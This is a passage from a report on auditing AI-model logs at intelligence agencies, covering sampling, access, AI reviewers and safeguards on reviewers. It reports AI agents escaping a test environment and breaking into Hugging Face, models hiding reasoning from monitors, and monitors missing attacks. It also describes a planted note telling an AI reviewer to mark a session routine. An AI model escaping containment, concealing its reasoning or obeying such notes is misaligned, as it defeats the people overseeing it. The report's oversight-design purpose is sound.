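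An automated filter can examine every record, but rare abuse creates a different problem. Suppose the filter catches a share $s$ = 80 percent of abusive records and wrongly flags a share $f$ = 0.1 percent of the rest. The daily number of flags is

$$sA + f(N - A) = 80 + 15{,}000 \approx 15{,}080$$

Only 80 of these flags are real, or about one in 190. If each flag took five minutes to check, the office would need nearly 160 people working full time, and most of them would go a day without seeing a real case. Reducing false flags would raise the share of real ones much more than catching more abuse would. Cutting false flags tenfold would raise it to about one in 20, while catching every case of abuse would raise it only to one in 151.

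Ten prompts a day is well above actual use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported in May that the platform had processed more than 57 million prompts since its launch in December, or roughly 350,000 a day. At that volume, the same filter would produce about 350 flags a day, which four people could check. If abuse were equally rare, still only one flag in 190 would be real. AI agents could quickly push the volume back up, because one instruction from a person can lead an agent to make hundreds of requests.

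### Choosing records by risk

A reviewer can do much better by looking first where abuse is most likely or most harmful. This includes records of senior users, whose subordinates are unlikely to challenge them, prompts about people inside the country, and sessions in which someone had disabled a safeguard. Suppose these criteria select 150,000 of the 15 million records, including 60 of the 100 abusive ones.

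| Method | Records to read each day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of everything | 10,000 | 6% chance of finding any abuse |
| Larger random sample of everything | 440,000 | 95% chance |
| Filter on everything | 15,080 | Finds 80 of the 100 |
| Random sample of the high-risk group | 10,000 | 98% chance; finds about 4 on average |
| Filter on the high-risk group | About 200 | Finds 48 of the 100 |

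In the last case, about one flag in four marks real abuse, so a few people could review the flags. But they would never see the 40 abusive records outside the group. The result also depends on how well the criteria pick out abuse. If the group contained only six abusive records, the chance of finding one in a sample of 10,000 would fall to 34 percent. If the criteria were no better than guessing, the chance would be about 7 percent.

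British inspectors already combine both approaches. In an account quoted by Vieth and Wetzling, they describe taking random samples of MI5 staff's applications to use bulk communications data and searching for particular words, such as "journalist". Vieth and Wetzling also recommend keeping statistics on deletions, which would show when an agency had suddenly deleted more data than usual.

A computer can run some checks without anyone reading a prompt, such as comparing the list of people allowed to use a dataset with the list of people who opened it. Dutch reviewers found that intelligence staff had repeatedly accessed a sensitive dataset without authorization, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). The two Dutch intelligence services have since said they will log more of what happens in their systems.

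An official who learns the criteria can avoid them, for instance by having a junior colleague type the request. The reviewer should therefore keep the criteria secret, change them often and continue to read some records at random. The random records also give a rough idea of how much abuse the criteria miss.

### From a suspicious record to a finding

Suppose a flagged prompt shows that a manager asked a model for everything known about a named journalist. The reviewer should first secure a copy of the session, because the agency might delete it, even for a good reason, as Norway's intelligence service did with subject lines it had stored unlawfully. The reviewer should then examine the manager's other sessions from the same weeks, the documents the model retrieved and the case file. If the manager opened an espionage case before writing the prompt, the search may have been lawful. If the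 manager opened the case a week after the search, or never opened one, the reviewer has good reason to ask why.

Only the people involved can explain some things, such as who wanted the profile and what happened to it. The Dutch review committee, CTIVD, can question intelligence staff under oath and often interviews them to interpret what it has found in their systems, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*. A reviewer would do well to ask the manager for an account before showing the log, and to question the manager's supervisor separately. If either account contradicts the log, the reviewer should ask for a document from the time. Britain's inspectors dropped a correct finding about MI5 after accepting the agency's later account without such a document.

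The agency under review should not decide which questions the reviewer may ask. Goyal and colleagues describe a recent inquiry whose subject had influence over the questions. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

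The Dutch committee lets the services correct factual errors and identify state secrets before it publishes a report. It sends what it can't publish in confidence to ministers and a parliamentary committee, and later asks what the services have done about its recommendations. A report on AI logs would also need to state how many records existed, how many the reviewer read and how the reviewer chose them. Without this information, readers couldn't tell whether "no violations found" meant that the agency had followed the rules or that the reviewer hadn't checked the relevant records.

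### Four kinds of access compared

How the logs reach the reviewer determines which of these steps are possible.

| Kind of access | What the agency can still hide | What the reviewer must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of all logs | Systems it doesn't log or declare | Storage, security and search for the whole collection |
| Access on request | Anything the reviewer doesn't know to ask for, and records its staff leave out | Few records, but long waits and arguments over scope |
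| Direct access | Systems and compartments outside the reviewer's account | Unfamiliar systems, often on the agency's premises |
| Automatic alerts | Anything the alert rules don't cover | False alarms, and rules that need constant updating |

Storing a full copy would be much easier than protecting it from foreign spies. Cankaya cites data from a commercial service on which the average request and its answer together came to about 6,000 tokens. At that length, 15 million exchanges would take up a few hundred gigabytes of text, which fits on one ordinary disk.

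Access on request suits a reviewer who already has a tip, but it is poorly suited to discovering abuse, because each request reveals to the agency what the reviewer suspects. In 2019 Vieth and Wetzling counted six European bodies with direct access to agencies' systems, in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The British, Danish and Norwegian bodies used terminals on the agencies' premises, while the Swiss body could log in from its own office. Vieth and Wetzling caution that direct access is not full access, since agencies usually keep some restrictions. But direct access makes reviews unpredictable, which gives officials a reason to follow the rules even when nobody is checking.

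France's surveillance commission, the CNCTR, is another candidate for the list. According to *Features of oversight bodies*, it has permanent, direct access to the registers of surveillance techniques, the collected intelligence and the services' transcripts. A reviewer with similar access to AI logs could compare a model's answer with the intercept behind it.

Automatic alerts are the fastest option, but whoever writes the rules decides what counts as suspicious. If the agency writes them, it can leave out the conduct it most wants to hide. If the reviewer writes them but the agency's engineers install them, a careless or dishonest engineer could disable a rule, and the reviewer would see only fewer alerts than usual. The reviewer could test the system by inserting fake abusive sessions and checking whether they set off alerts.

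### AI as a reviewer

A second model could do much of the checking that would otherwise take 160 people. Suppose it read the 15,080 flags and kept 90 percent of the real abuses and 1 percent of the false alarms. About 220 flags would remain, and about one in three would be real. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. If both misclassified the same kinds of prompt, the second check would remove fewer false alarms, and both could miss the same abuses.

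A monitor may also be less accurate than its test results suggest when someone has prepared to evade it. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that one AI monitor missed less than 0.5 percent of an agent's harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23 percent in harder ones. That study tested whether a monitor could catch a misbehaving AI, not an official misusing an AI that follows instructions. So the assumption that a filter would catch 80 percent of officials' abuses is a guess until someone measures it. The reviewer could use the fake sessions to estimate the rate, at least for the kinds of abuse they had thought to imitate.

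The log can also contain text meant to deceive the AI reviewer. An official could end a prompt with a note saying that security staff had approved the session and that any system reading it should mark it as routine. A foreign intelligence service could plant a similar note in a document that the agency's model later retrieved. Developers train models to treat such text as material to examine and not as instructions, but this doesn't always work. A keyword search doesn't follow instructions in the text it scans, so it is a useful backup, as is having people read some of the sessions the AI has cleared.

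Using the vendor's own model, as reviewers might with the tools OpenAI is offering to oversight bodies, also carries a risk. If a developer or an intruder had given the model a secret loyalty, a copy of it might overlook evidence of that loyalty. A reviewer could instead run an open-source model on separate machines. The best of these are some months behind the leading closed models, but they can probably judge most ordinary prompts well enough.

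### Reasoning that models don't write down

Forethought considers AI systems easier to audit than people, partly because the systems often write out their reasoning. That advantage is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute and dated December 2, reports that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

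The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study, used a wider set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The institute had no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

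The visible reasoning in a log may be incomplete or misleading. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. This problem matters much more when a reviewer wants to know why a model recommended a particular building as a target than when an official gives an improper order, which still appears in the prompt.

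The reviewer could investigate what influenced a recommendation without trusting the model's explanation. The log shows which documents the model retrieved, and the reviewer could run the request again with one of them removed. If the model no longer made the recommendation without an old satellite image, the image probably influenced it. This test requires the same version of the model, so an agency would have to keep old versions as well as old logs. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that progress in AI capabilities should not reduce people's ability to scrutinize the systems. Agencies could support that aim by buying only models with readable reasoning.

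### Controls on the reviewers

A team that could read every log would know more secrets than almost anyone in the agency. Foreign spies would try to recruit its members, and some members might abuse their access, as NSA employees did when they looked up former partners.

One safeguard is to admit each reviewer to only a few compartments, but then nobody would notice a pattern running through several of them. The office could reduce this problem with a shared index containing only a code for each user, the time, the system and the type of alert. If the same code kept appearing in two compartments, the office could ask for one reviewer to be admitted to both.

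The Pentagon already gives an internal overseer much broader access. A directive described in FAS's *DoD: Intelligence Secrecy Must Yield to Internal Oversight* gives the department's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to information about defense intelligence, including special access programs. The directive gives outsiders no rights, but it weakens the argument that compartments make comprehensive review impossible.

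Redaction can protect the most sensitive details. Software could replace an informant's name with the same code every time it appears, so that a reviewer could follow the person through many sessions. But an agency that controlled the redaction could also remove evidence of its own misconduct, so reviewers would need to compare a random sample of redacted sessions with the originals, much as the appeals court proposed in the AT&T case.

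Reviewers should also log their own searches, with a written reason for each one. Letting the agency under review hold that log would be unwise, given the CIA's intrusion into the Senate staff's drive. A judge or a separate inspector general could hold it and check a sample. The rules should forbid reviewers from searching for employees' political opinions or their doubts about a policy. Otherwise, analysts might stop asking a model whether an order is legal, for fear that someone would later use the question against them.
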